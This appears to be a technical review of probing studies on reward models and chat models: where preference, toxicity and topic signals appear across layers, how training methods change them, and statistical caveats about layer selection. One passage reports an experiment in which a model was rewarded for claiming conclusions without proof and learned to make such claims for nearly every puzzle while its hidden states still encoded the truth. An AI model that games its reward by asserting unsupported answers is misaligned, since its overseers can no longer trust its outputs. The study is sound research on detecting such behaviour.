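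Nine of the models in the study were reward models with a single score, including ArmoRM and two from the Skywork series. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that rewards read from a middle layer had a correlation with human labels 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the final scores did. In their one example, the correlation rose from 0.055 at the output to 0.355 at the best layer. This is the most direct evidence here that a reward model's intermediate states can hold more preference information than its final score reflects. But they mention it only in passing, without naming the benchmark or explaining how they chose the layer. A correlation of 0.055 means that the final scores barely tracked the human labels, so the benchmark was probably adversarial. If they picked the best of 30 or more layers using the test data, that would also have inflated the 0.355 figure.

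They also changed hidden states during the computation to find out what determines a judge's verdict, a different question from whether a probe can predict the human label.

### Probes against finished reward models

*JudgeBreak* compares probes on a general language model with reward models trained by others. It covers 95 settings, from summaries and safety to 33 genres of writing. Probes on Qwen3-32B ranked 78.1% of pairs correctly on average, against 70.1% for the best reward model or for GPT-5.4 as a judge without examples. The probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so large wins in some settings account for much of their higher average.

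The largest gap was on creative writing rated by experts, where the probes were 96% accurate on individual dimensions of quality and the reward models were 11% to 15% accurate. Reversing the reward models' rankings would make them 85% to 89% accurate, so their scores contain a lot of information about what the experts preferred. Unlike the reward models, the probes had labels from each setting and could learn which direction the experts preferred. Much of the 80-point gap therefore comes from having the labels, not from better information in the hidden states. A fairer comparison would fit a probe to the reward model's own states, or at least use a few labels to decide whether a high score indicates better or worse writing.

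Choosing the layer by cross-validation added 8 points on average, and the best layers differed between model families. The choice of layer made almost no difference for Sadeghi and Becker's probes, so how much it matters depends on the task. A preference study that probes only one layer, such as the last, could easily underestimate how much information about preference a model contains.

### How much of preference is topic and toxicity?

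If people mostly rejected replies for being rude or off-topic, a preference probe would need little more than the toxicity and on-topic signals. Oprea and Bâra came closest to testing this by giving the OpenAssistant encoder extra inputs for each reply, including a toxicity score from a separate classifier and the similarity between the prompt and the reply. Accuracy on HH-RLHF was 72% with text alone, 78% when toxicity was added, and 77% when similarity was added instead. Adding both, along with the reply's length and whether it was a refusal, raised accuracy to 83%.

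These gains are surprisingly large given what Oprea and Bâra found in the data. Toxicity was close to zero for nearly all replies, chosen or rejected, although rejected ones had more extreme values. Similarity to the prompt had almost the same distribution in both groups.

A feature can be useful even if its distributions for chosen and rejected replies overlap. If the chosen reply scores 0.80 against 0.79 on one prompt and 0.50 against 0.49 on another, the higher similarity score identifies it both times, although chosen and rejected replies have similar scores overall. But a gain of six points requires many such pairs. Suppose the text model was already right on 72% of the pairs in which toxicity makes a difference. Even if adding the toxicity score corrected every mistake in them, they would have to make up 21% of the dataset. That is hard to reconcile with toxicity scores that are nearly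 all close to zero. Oprea and Bâra attribute the gains to interactions between features, but toxicity helped even when it was the only feature added, which interactions can explain only if toxicity interacted with the text. They report no repeated runs or error bars, so the size of the effect is in doubt until someone repeats the experiment.

The gains would also not measure how much toxicity and topic explain people's preferences. A text model can detect insults and irrelevance by itself, so some of its 72% may already come from detecting them. Predicting preference from the toxicity and similarity scores alone would be a direct test.

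Neither the on-topic signal nor the toxicity signal can help when both replies are on topic and civil. In one HH-RLHF conversation that Oprea and Bâra analyze, someone says they feel much better when drunk. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead of alcohol. In the rejected reply, the assistant says it is glad the person is enjoying their drinking and asks how they feel without it. Both replies are polite and on topic, so ranking them requires some idea of what good advice is.

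This limits what topic and toxicity can achieve together. Let f be the share of pairs in which exactly one reply is toxic or off topic, and assume that people always reject it. Perfect detectors would get all of these pairs right and half of the others by guessing, so their accuracy would be

f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

With f = 20%, the accuracy is 60%. A preference probe that scores 58% to 62% on HH-RLHF could therefore get all of its above-chance accuracy from 16% to 24% of the pairs and perform at chance on the rest.

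To test whether a preference probe detects more than toxicity and fit, an experimenter could label every reply for both, keep only the pairs in which the two replies are equal on both and similar in length, and train and test the probe on those pairs. Accuracy above chance would then have to come from something else. The experimenter could also remove the influence of toxicity and fit from the hidden states before training the probe, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did with surface features. Neither test appears to have been published for a reward model.

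## What does training on preferences change in a reward model's layers?

A researcher can measure what preference training changes by comparing a reward model with the pretrained model it was made from. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, records the hidden states of the same tokens at the same layers, and fits the same kind of probe to each model. Apart from chance, any difference in probe accuracy then comes from the preference training. A comparison with some other language model is much weaker, because the two models would also differ in pretraining data, size and hidden-state length.

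The measured change also depends on which earlier model the reward model is compared with. Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been through preference training. Comparing Skywork-Reward with that model measures only what the last stage of training added, while comparing it with the base version of Llama 3.1 also includes the effects of instruction tuning.

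The loss gives some idea of what to expect. Let Δ = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected) be the difference between the two scores, with h the state that the reward head receives. The gradient of the loss at the chosen reply's state is

∂loss/∂h_chosen = −(1 − σ(Δ)) w,

and at the rejected reply's state it has the opposite sign. Training therefore pushes the chosen state along w and the rejected state the other way. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.88 when the chosen reply trails by two points, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.12 when the chosen reply leads by two points, so training mostly works on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Nothing in this gradient directly removes information about topic or toxicity. But training can't adjust one state at a time. It changes weights that all texts share, so other information can move or weaken as a side effect.

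### Has the signal moved or disappeared?

Suppose a toxicity probe fitted to the pretrained model's states has an AUROC of 0.92 on that model but only 0.76 when applied unchanged to the reward model. The reward model may contain less information about toxicity, or it may hold the same information in another direction. To find out which, the researcher fits a second probe to the reward model's states.

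| Old probe on the reward model | New probe on the reward model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As good as before | As good as before | Training hardly moved the signal |
| Worse | As good as before | The signal moved to another direction |
| Worse | Worse | The signal is less linearly decodable at this layer and token |
| Better or worse | Better than before | Training made the signal easier to read |

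A change of direction alone could explain the figures in the example. If the averages of the toxic and harmless texts lie two standard deviations apart, and the spread is the same in all directions, the best probe has an AUROC of 0.92. If training turns the line between the averages by 60 degrees, the gap along the old probe's direction shrinks to one standard deviation, because cos 60° = 0.5, and the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.76. At 90 degrees it would fall to 0.5. A new probe would still reach 0.92 in both cases.

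Using the same probe on the pretrained model and the reward model makes sense only because the reward model starts from the pretrained model's weights, so the 1,000th entry of the hidden state, for example, can keep roughly the same role. If the two models had been pretrained separately, there would be no reason to expect that entry to mean the same thing in both.

Training can also shift or rescale the states without changing the direction that encodes the signal. The old probe's threshold can then be wrong, so AUROC is a better measure than accuracy. A researcher can test for this by running the old probe on states standardised with the old means and standard deviations, then again with new ones computed from the reward model. If the new ones restore the probe's performance, the main change was in the position or scale of the states.

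Comparing the two probes' weight vectors is less reliable, because probes fitted to the same model can point in quite different directions, as Wehner and Fritz's did. Low similarity between the old and new probes is therefore weak evidence of a change unless probes fitted to different samples from one model are much more similar to each other.

### Evidence from models that write replies

Researchers have tried both kinds of probe on policies, which are models trained to write replies rather than score them. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on logic puzzles in which it had to say whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and deliberately rewarded the model for claiming without proof that the goal follows. In some runs,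 the model learned to claim this for nearly every puzzle. On the easier of the two task versions, a linear probe they had fitted before this training could still identify which goals actually followed.

The model's answers had become nearly useless for determining the truth, but the truth could still be read along the old direction. Similarly, a reward model's score might give toxicity little weight while a probe from the pretrained model still detected it.

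Bottman and Oblomkov also cite an experiment by Nabi (2026) with a different outcome: refitted probes stayed accurate after GRPO, but their direction rotated. Reinforcement learning can therefore leave a signal's direction unchanged or rotate it, and a study that uses only one of the two probes can't distinguish these cases from a loss of information.

Sinha and colleagues made the broadest comparison of training methods. They fitted difference probes to three chat models before and after preference training, which covered six methods and used versions of UltraFeedback. In each case they added small trainable matrices to the attention weights and left the MLP weights unchanged.

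Training with PPO (the standard reinforcement learning method in RLHF) or SimPO (a relative of DPO) barely changed the probes' performance. GRPO improved it, and KTO, which learns from single replies marked as good or bad, improved it most. DPO and another of its relatives, ORPO, made preference harder for the probes to detect in the Llama and Qwen models. The probes usually did best in the early-middle or middle-late layers.

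To investigate the causes, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders, which are networks that describe the states of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has one vector in the original model and one in the trained model. A feature has turned if these vectors point in different directions, and it has weakened if its vector is shorter in the trained model. DPO turned many shared features, while ORPO weakened many of them. The researchers conclude that DPO's rotation of features made preference harder to decode.

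Rotation alone can't have caused that, because they fitted a new probe to each model. If all the states rotate together, a new probe can rotate with them and be just as accurate. Its accuracy falls only if the signal shrinks relative to other variation, or if features that used to point in different directions start to overlap. The rotation may have caused such an overlap, but measuring each feature's angle separately doesn't show that it did.

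The ORPO result has a further problem: the training badly damaged the Llama model. Its score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades replies, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. After DPO the score was 6.45, although preference had become harder to detect with a probe. A policy can evidently write equally good replies even as a probe becomes worse at telling good replies from bad ones.

These changes may not carry over to reward models. A policy's state at the last token of a finished reply has to help predict what comes next, and none of the training methods in the experiment pass that state to a scoring head. All three models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment. Galatolo and Beloucif started from pretrained models and found that preference training hardly changed their probes' accuracy, but they also studied policies.

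### Six qualities in the last layer

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison with actual reward models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether a linear classifier can predict six qualities of a reply from a frozen reward model's last-layer state at the end token. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of replies rated for potential harm. The labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from HelpSteer, which has ratings from 0 to 4. The easy version merges the ratings into two classes and the hard version into three.

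The table compares Skywork-Reward with the chat model that Liu and colleagues built it from. The figures are percentages of test replies classified correctly in the easy version.

| Quality | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Skywork-Reward 8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4 | 89.0 | 54.5 |
| Helpfulness | 66.3 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 69.4 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 67.0 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
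| Complexity | 89.1 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 79.1 | 81.9 | 82.2 |

Skywork-Reward has the higher score on all six qualities. Huo and colleagues conclude from such differences that reward models capture human preferences in their states. The scores in the last column, from a much smaller reward model, are a reason to doubt this conclusion for five of the six qualities.

All six scores for an unrelated reward model based on OpenLLaMA are within 0.2 points of RM-Gemma-2B's. A third model, UltraRM-13B, has nearly the same numbers, but the last five are shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error. Different models would be unlikely to score this similarly unless their classifiers were giving nearly every reply the same label. The hard version splits up the unhelpful replies but leaves the "helpful" class unchanged, so a classifier that always predicts "helpful" should score the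 same in both versions. RM-Gemma-2B scores 71.7% in both, which supports this explanation.

If so, the last column shows what a classifier can achieve without using the hidden states, a baseline that Huo and colleagues don't report. This baseline averages 74.4%, just below the 75.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and above the averages of several other models. Skywork-Reward doesn't exceed it on any of the five HelpSteer qualities, so its improvement over the chat model on those qualities could come entirely from a classifier that gives the most common answer more often. The best reward model for correctness, URM-LLaMA-3-8B, is less than three points above the baseline.

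The harmlessness score rises by 8.6 points, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 test replies, and both models are well above the 54.5% baseline. This is the best evidence here that training on preferences makes one of the qualities easier to read. Harmlessness is related to the toxicity signal but broader, since PKU-SafeRLHF also counts dangerous advice in polite language as harmful. None of the six qualities is the same as the on-topic signal, but helpfulness comes closest, because HelpSteer gives its lowest ratings to replies that miss what the user wanted.

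The way the classifiers were trained may explain why so many seem to give the same answer for every input. Each one made a single pass through the training data in batches of 128, or between 77 and 115 updates, at a very low learning rate. With so few small updates, the result depends on the scale of the hidden states as well as their content, and a classifier trained on small states may barely move from its starting point. Some models score around 20% on coherence in the hard version, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three classes. A logistic regression run to convergence on standardised states could give quite different results.

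This also may not be a clean comparison of models before and after preference training. Huo and colleagues describe their baselines in one place as models without preference training and in another as reward models trained on preference data. The baselines' names suggest the first description is correct, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained on preferences as a chat model.

### Do better probe scores mean better training?

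Huo and colleagues also tested whether MRMBench scores predict how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs. They then used each reward model to train a copy of the same language model with PPO, and measured how often the trained copy's replies beat the original model's. For each of the six qualities, reward models' scores on the hard version of MRMBench correlated with these win rates at above 0.8.

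The ten reward models differed in how much training data they had and which model they started from. More data should improve both the probe score and the final language model, so the two would correlate even if the probes measured only general quality. This makes it hard to conclude that, for example, the coherence probe identifies what makes a model's replies more coherent. A more specific test would compare reward models that are equally good overall but differ in one trait, such as coherence.

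For overall performance, MRMBench had a correlation of 0.89 with the win rate, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two tests in which a reward model ranks replies. With only ten reward models, the 95% interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.59 to 0.97, so the advantage over RM-Bench could be due to chance.

The benchmark uses only the last layer. In a separate check, Huo and colleagues tested four layers in each of two reward models, and the last layer did best every time. Information about the six qualities may become clearer toward the end of a reward model, where the loss acts most directly. But the hidden state is a running sum that tends to grow with depth, and its larger size could also help a classifier trained for so few steps. The check doesn't separate these two explanations, and it includes no pretrained models.

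A second method from the same study averages the states of replies that share a label and measures how far a new state lies from each average, without using a classifier. This distance depends on the whole state, including the many directions that don't affect the reward. A short distance to the harmlessness averages therefore doesn't show that the reward relies on harmlessness, although Huo and colleagues interpret it as a sign that it does. A question about pipe bombs may lie close to those averages simply because PKU-SafeRLHF contains similar questions.

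The distance can still be useful for identifying texts that are unlike the labeled examples. Dropping the most distant examples from PPO training gave a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% for dropping the same number at random.

### ArmoRM's ratings of its own states

ArmoRM already produces 19 labeled ratings, which a researcher could use to study separate qualities. For example, they could split replies into those with high and low helpfulness ratings and train a probe on the last-layer state to predict the group. The probe would almost certainly do well, but its accuracy would not show whether the rating measures helpfulness.

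ArmoRM computes rating k from the final state h as a_k·h + c_k, and Nadaf confirms that this step is a single linear layer. If m is the median rating, the label that the probe has to predict is "high" exactly when

a_k·h + c_k − m > 0.

This is a linear classifier on h, so a probe with weights a_k and constant c_k − m would be 100% accurate. A trained probe falls short only because it has too few examples, too strong a penalty, or a compressed version of h. The same would be true for a meaningless 20th rating with random weights. A probe at an earlier layer would not be circular, but it would still measure only how well that layer predicts ArmoRM's rating.

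Validating a rating requires labels from outside the model. One good test uses pairs of replies that people rated very differently on one quality and about the same on the others. The matching rating should rank these pairs correctly, and more often than the other 18 ratings do. If a safety rating picks the more helpful reply as often as the helpfulness rating does, the two ratings aren't as separate as their names imply. Ordinary preference pairs don't work for this test, because the chosen reply may be better on several qualities at once or may have been chosen for a reason unrelated to the rating.

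MRMBench uses outside labels, but it tests ArmoRM's final state rather than its 19 ratings. A new classifier trained on that state scored 83.2% for harmlessness and 67.5% for helpfulness. Always giving the same answer would probably score higher than 67.5% on helpfulness.

In the hard version, ArmoRM has the same results on all six qualities as another reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1. This would be expected if FsfairX is the reward model that Wang and colleagues froze before fitting the 19 ratings, since both would then have the same hidden states. In the easy version, their results differ by up to 1.5 points. If the hidden states are the same, that difference must come from fitting the classifiers, so it roughly shows how much an MRMBench score can vary without any change in the model.

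### Applying the reward head to earlier layers

A reward model's own head can also serve as a probe before the last layer. Nadaf calls this the reward lens. It takes the trained weights w and constant b and applies them to the state after each layer ℓ:

r_ℓ = w·h_ℓ + b.

The reward lens adapts the "logit lens", in which a researcher applies a language model's final unembedding to earlier states to see which next token they would favor. In a sense it is also a carried-over probe, because the researcher fits nothing new and carries a direction from the last layer to earlier ones rather than from one model to another.

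For each preference pair, Nadaf calculates the difference in r_ℓ between the preferred and rejected replies. He finds the first layer where this difference has the same sign as its final value and is at least half as large. He calls that layer's position in the stack, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the crystallisation depth. He used RewardBench pairs, 95 for verbosity and 200 for each of the other qualities. The table gives the average depth, with the standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of the final difference.

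| Quality | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final difference | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork-Reward, the difference reaches half its final value at about layer 29 of 32 for all four qualities. For one helpfulness pair, the MLP blocks in the last three layers added 0.91, 1.90 and 5.60 points to the difference, so most of the movement along w came right at the end. (Changing the blocks' outputs gave a very different ranking of their importance.)

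ArmoRM's depths are lower and vary much more between pairs. Nadaf attributes this to the model's 19 ratings and its gate, but Wang and colleagues fitted both to a finished reward model with frozen layers, so neither could have changed how those layers process a reply. The lens also leaves out the gate and uses the plain average of the 19 ratings' weights, so ArmoRM's results describe a direction that the model never uses by itself to compute its final score.

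The size of the final differences offers a simpler explanation. In ArmoRM, the four depths follow the same order as the final differences, from correctness (the smallest) to safety (the largest). If the final difference is only 0.02, a fluctuation of 0.01 in an early layer can reach the halfway mark. The definition counts that first crossing even if the difference later disappears and builds up again. This would make small differences appear to form early and would increase the variation between pairs. Using the layer where the difference crosses the halfway mark for good would reduce this problem.

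The lens's results are also hard to compare across layers because it skips normalisation. The model rescales the final state before the head computes the score, but the lens multiplies w by the earlier states without rescaling them. Suppose the preferred and rejected replies differ by the same angle at layers 16 and 32, but the states are ten times longer at layer 32. The lens then shows only a tenth of the final difference at layer 16, although both layers would give the same difference after rescaling.

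Nadaf reports that the depths hardly change if he normalises the states at every layer. If so, growth in the states' length doesn't explain Skywork's late depths. He also argues that the missing step affects only absolute sizes, and that he never compares these across layers. But finding the halfway mark requires comparing an early difference with the final one.

### Why the lens can be late when a probe is early

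Skywork's depth of 0.9 is compatible with probes that predict preference from the middle layers, because a new probe can use any direction and the lens can use only one.

Suppose a model's state at layer 15 is (s, 0), where s represents the quality of a reply. The reward head has weights (0, 1), so it uses only the second number. The lens applies this head to layer 15 and gives every reply a score of zero, while a new probe with weights (1, 0) ranks all replies perfectly. If layer 29 copies s into the second number, the state becomes (s, s) and the lens gives each reply a score of s. In this example, layer 29 only copies existing information about quality to where the head can use it.

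The two methods also measure different things, since a probe's accuracy depends on how often it ranks a pair correctly, while the crystallisation depth depends on how large the difference along w has become. If that difference is 0.1 at layer 15 for every pair and 6 at the end, the crystallisation depth is late, but the reward head could already rank every pair correctly at layer 15. Reporting the lens's accuracy at each layer would make the lens easier to compare with a probe.

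The lens is one possible linear probe, so with enough data, the best linear probe at a layer should rank pairs at least as well. A good result with the lens is therefore evidence that preference is linearly decodable at that layer, but a poor result doesn't rule this out.

A third method, between these two, is the "tuned lens" for language models, which Nadaf mentions. It fits a linear map and a constant at each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction. For a reward model, this would be a linear regression that predicts the final score from the state at each layer. It would show how early the final score becomes predictable, whichever direction encodes it, while a preference probe shows how early people's choices become predictable.

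A researcher could also apply Skywork-Reward's head to the model from which training began, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by taking the dot product of w and the difference between two replies' final states. If this already ranked most pairs correctly, training would have found a direction that separated better replies from worse ones in the original model. If it ranked pairs no better than chance but a newly fitted probe did well, the chat model would already have contained the information, and training would have changed the final states so that the information lay along w.

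## What does a rise or peak in accuracy across layers mean?

When a probe predicts a label better at layer 15 than at layer 5, the model may seem to have learned something about the text in between. By the data processing inequality, it can't have. Let Y be the label, H_ℓ the states of all tokens after layer ℓ, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

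I(Y; H_(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(Y; H_ℓ).

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves a closely related result for any deterministic model. The next layer computes H_(ℓ+1) from H_ℓ alone, so H_(ℓ+1) can't contain any information about the label that H_ℓ doesn't. The original text therefore contains at least as much information about whether people preferred a reply as any layer does.

### How accuracy can rise anyway

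The inequality covers all the token states together, but a probe usually gets a single pooled vector p_ℓ. The model computes p_(ℓ+1) from the states of many tokens, so p_(ℓ+1) can contain information that p_ℓ lacks. For example, if the label depends on the third word, an attention head can copy that word's vector to the last token. The last token's state can then gain all the information about the label, although the total across all tokens hasn't changed.

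The average of a text's token states can also gain information about its class from one layer to the next. Suppose a text has two tokens, whose states are +1 and −1 in one class and −1 and +1 in the other. The mean is 0 in both classes, so a probe trained on it can only guess. If the next layer makes the second token's state match the first, the means become +1 and −1, and a probe can classify every text correctly.

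Information can also be in the right vector but in a form that a linear classifier can't use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encryption. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, but a human reader can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. "Usable information" depends on which predictors are allowed, and unlike mutual information, it can increase with processing. A probing curve measures the information that linear classifiers can use. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point about the encoder BERT, whose states provably contain the same information as the sentence but are much more useful to other models.

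The shape of the curve can also depend on the amount of training data. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) explains that the inequality rules out a benefit from processing only for an ideal classifier, and that a classifier trained on a limited sample can still gain from it. Accuracy may therefore rise partly because probes need fewer examples at later layers. A researcher can check this by drawing the curve for 500, 5,000 and 50,000 training pairs. If the early layers catch up as the data grow, they already had a good linear boundary, but the probes needed more examples to find it.

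If accuracy rises late at the last token but early at the reply's other tokens, attention probably moved the information to the last token. If no linear probe works at any token before layer 16 but a small neural network does at layer 8, the model probably changed the information into a form that a linear probe can read. Both can happen at once, and any probe that uses one token at a time would miss information spread over several tokens.

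### Three curves from one model

The shape of the accuracy curve depends heavily on the label, even within one model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer chat model, 784 factual questions. Kazei probed the last prompt token's state at every layer, before the model began to answer.

One probe predicted whether a question concerned the period after the model's training data ended. Its accuracy was high from the early layers on. Nearly all of these questions name a year, so the probe needed little more than information about that year. High accuracy from the early layers on usually means that words or surface features are enough to predict the label, as they often are for toxicity.

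A second probe predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, using only the 549 questions on which it did one or the other. Accuracy rose steadily to the last layer. This makes sense because the model computes its first answer token from that layer's state with a single linear map, and its refusals tend to open with the same few words. Alain and Bengio give a similar explanation for the rising curves in their image classifiers. They argue that training directly pushes the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. We would therefore expect a steady rise to the end for a label that the model's output depends on, which in a reward model is preference.

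The last point on such a curve needs a separate check, however. Of Kazei's stored states, only those for layer 28, the last layer, had passed through the model's final normalisation. This step can cause a jump or drop in accuracy at that layer.

A third probe predicted whether the answer would be correct, and its accuracy peaked in the middle of the network. But its best layer was only 2.4 points more accurate than the strongest of four baselines that used only information about the question, and the probe's accuracy varied by more than that between test folds. For the 153 questions about obscure facts, accuracy at nearly every layer was within one standard deviation of the best layer's, which was itself 2.5 points below the strongest baseline. The peak is therefore not evidence that the model computes the answer at a particular depth.

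### Why middle layers often beat the last one

Peaks in the middle are still common where the signal is strong. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the states of every layer on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average advantage was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

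Skean and colleagues connect this with compression. They treat the token states of one prompt as a matrix and measure its entropy, which is low when most of the variation lies along a few directions. In decoders trained to predict the next token, entropy drops in the middle layers and rises again later. They suggest that the middle layers discard low-level noise and keep what matters for the task, while the last layer becomes too specialised for predicting the next token.

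Image models provide some evidence that next-token training causes the middle peak. In four vision Transformers with other training objectives, probe accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. AIM, which is trained to predict the next image patch, showed both the entropy dip and the middle peak, but it is only one model. The compression explanation fits BERT badly. BERT is bidirectional and its entropy stays high in all layers, yet Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers beat the last in every type of model they tested. They also found that entropy and similar measures were closely related to task performance across the layers of one small decoder, but all of these quantities change smoothly with depth, so they could be related without one causing the other.

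*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) identifies a cause for the entropy dip. In the middle layers of many decoders, the state of the first token, usually a start-of-text marker, becomes very large. If M is its squared length and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the other states, the largest direction accounts for at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. With a first state 1,000 times as long as each of 300 others, this is 99.97%, whatever the other tokens contain. When the researchers prevented the first token's state from growing in Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

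This weakens the idea that compression makes labels easier to read. In a decoder, the first token's state is the same for every text that starts with the same marker, so it contains no information about the label. A probe on the last token doesn't use that state. Low entropy in the whole matrix may therefore be weak evidence about the states the probe uses.

The first token's enormous state can affect a probe on the mean of all tokens. If this state is B and a text has n tokens, B contributes B/n to the mean. In the example above, B/n is 10 times as large as a typical state for a text of 100 tokens and 5 times as large for a text of 200. The mean would then contain a very clear measure of text length in the layers where B is large. If people tend to prefer longer replies, that alone could produce a peak in the middle of a preference curve. Leaving the first token out of the mean avoids the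 problem.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that decoders mix information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of their layers, compress it until about 85%, and then refine it to predict the next token. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, newly fitted linear probes performed best somewhere between 25% and 75% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. The logit lens improved little until about halfway, then kept improving until the end. The reward lens and newly fitted preference probes may differ in the same way.

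The late fall also varies in size. In the six models of *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), probe accuracy peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the layers and then fell by 7 to 12 points. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) probed for whether a mathematical question is impossible to answer. In Qwen-7B, AUROC fell from 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 to 0.845 at the last layer, but in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B it stayed close to its peak. All three models were trained to predict the next token, so that training can't fully explain the fall.

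Accuracy can fall because information is lost, which the inequality allows. The last token's state may also lose information that remains at other tokens, or later layers may add so much other variation that a probe trained on limited data can no longer find the signal. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) suggests that late layers mix signals, which makes them harder for simple classifiers to separate. If so, a small neural network should lose less accuracy than a linear probe.

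A reward model's last layers no longer have to predict the next token, and training directly pushes the final state to make preference linearly readable. Preference accuracy should therefore fall less in the late layers than it does in a language model, or not at all. Topic and toxicity could still become harder to read near the end, because the reward head needs them only to the extent that they affect the score. The evidence is mixed. Huo and colleagues found that the last of the four layers they tested was best for all six of their qualities, while Mukherjee and Sitaram reported that rewards read from a middle layer agreed better with human labels than the final scores did. Neither result comes from fitting a new preference probe at every layer.

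### The same accuracy from different directions

A probe can perform about equally well across several layers even when the way the model encodes the label changes a lot between them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had the chat model Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, a number that is higher for tasks the model chooses more readily. They fitted a penalised linear regression at each of 20 layers to predict a task's utility from the state at the token that ends the user's turn.

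The study measures a model's choices of what to do, not people's choices between replies, so the layer depths may not apply to human preference. It is useful because it compares the probes' directions as well as their accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual utility on new tasks was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to about 0.8 in layers 26 to 35, then declined slowly. From this curve alone, the model appears to have a preference signal almost from the start, which later layers only sharpen.

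The probes' weight vectors suggest that the direction that best predicts utilities changes between early and late layers. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were close to perpendicular to those from late layers. The directions settled only from about layer 26 on, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between any two layers and at least 0.8 between neighbors. Since low similarity alone is weak evidence, Gilg and colleagues also applied each layer's probe to the states of the other layers. From layer 26 on, a probe from one layer predicted utilities well at any other, but early probes did poorly on late states and vice versa. Growth in the states' overall size can't explain this, because multiplying all predictions by the same number doesn't change their correlation with the utilities.

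The early probe may have relied mostly on the kind of task. If a model avoids harmful requests, a probe that only detects alarming words will predict its choices fairly well. An experiment at layer 32 shows how this could happen. The researchers removed the probe's direction from the states, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this several times. The new probes were almost as accurate as the first on familiar topics, but on topics left out of training, accuracy collapsed after the first removal. Several directions can therefore predict the same label almost equally well on ordinary test data, although only one generalises.

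For a reward model, the equivalent test would be to train preference probes on some topics and test them on others at every layer, then apply each layer's probe to the other layers. If probes at layers 8 and 24 both reach 62% accuracy but the layer 8 probe fails on new topics, the two layers don't contain the same information about preference. Neither test shows where the model uses the signal. In Gemma, changing the states affected its choices most around layer 23, which is earlier than the layer where the probes were most accurate.

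### How much does picking the best layer inflate the score?

Suppose a researcher tests a preference probe on 200 pairs and the hidden states contain no signal. Each layer's accuracy has an expected value of 50% and a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 points. The largest of 32 independent, normally distributed values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of 32 layers would therefore average about 57% with no signal at all, close to some of the results reported for HH-RLHF.

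The real inflation is smaller because neighboring layers have similar states, so their probes make many of the same mistakes. If the accuracies of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected inflation would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), falling from 7.3 points to 3.3. A researcher can measure the inflation for a particular model by randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, refitting the probes at all layers and recording the best accuracy. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the best accuracy gets by chance, given the correlations between layers.

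Selecting the best layer also affects claims that middle layers beat the last one. If a model had 32 equally good layers, some other layer would outscore the last in 31 of 32 tests, or 97%. Skean and colleagues found that this happened in nearly every task, but that is weak evidence that middle layers are better. Their 16% gain averaged over many tasks is more convincing because it is hard to explain by chance. Kazei warns of a similar bias in comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, so a lead of a couple of points for the probe is unremarkable.

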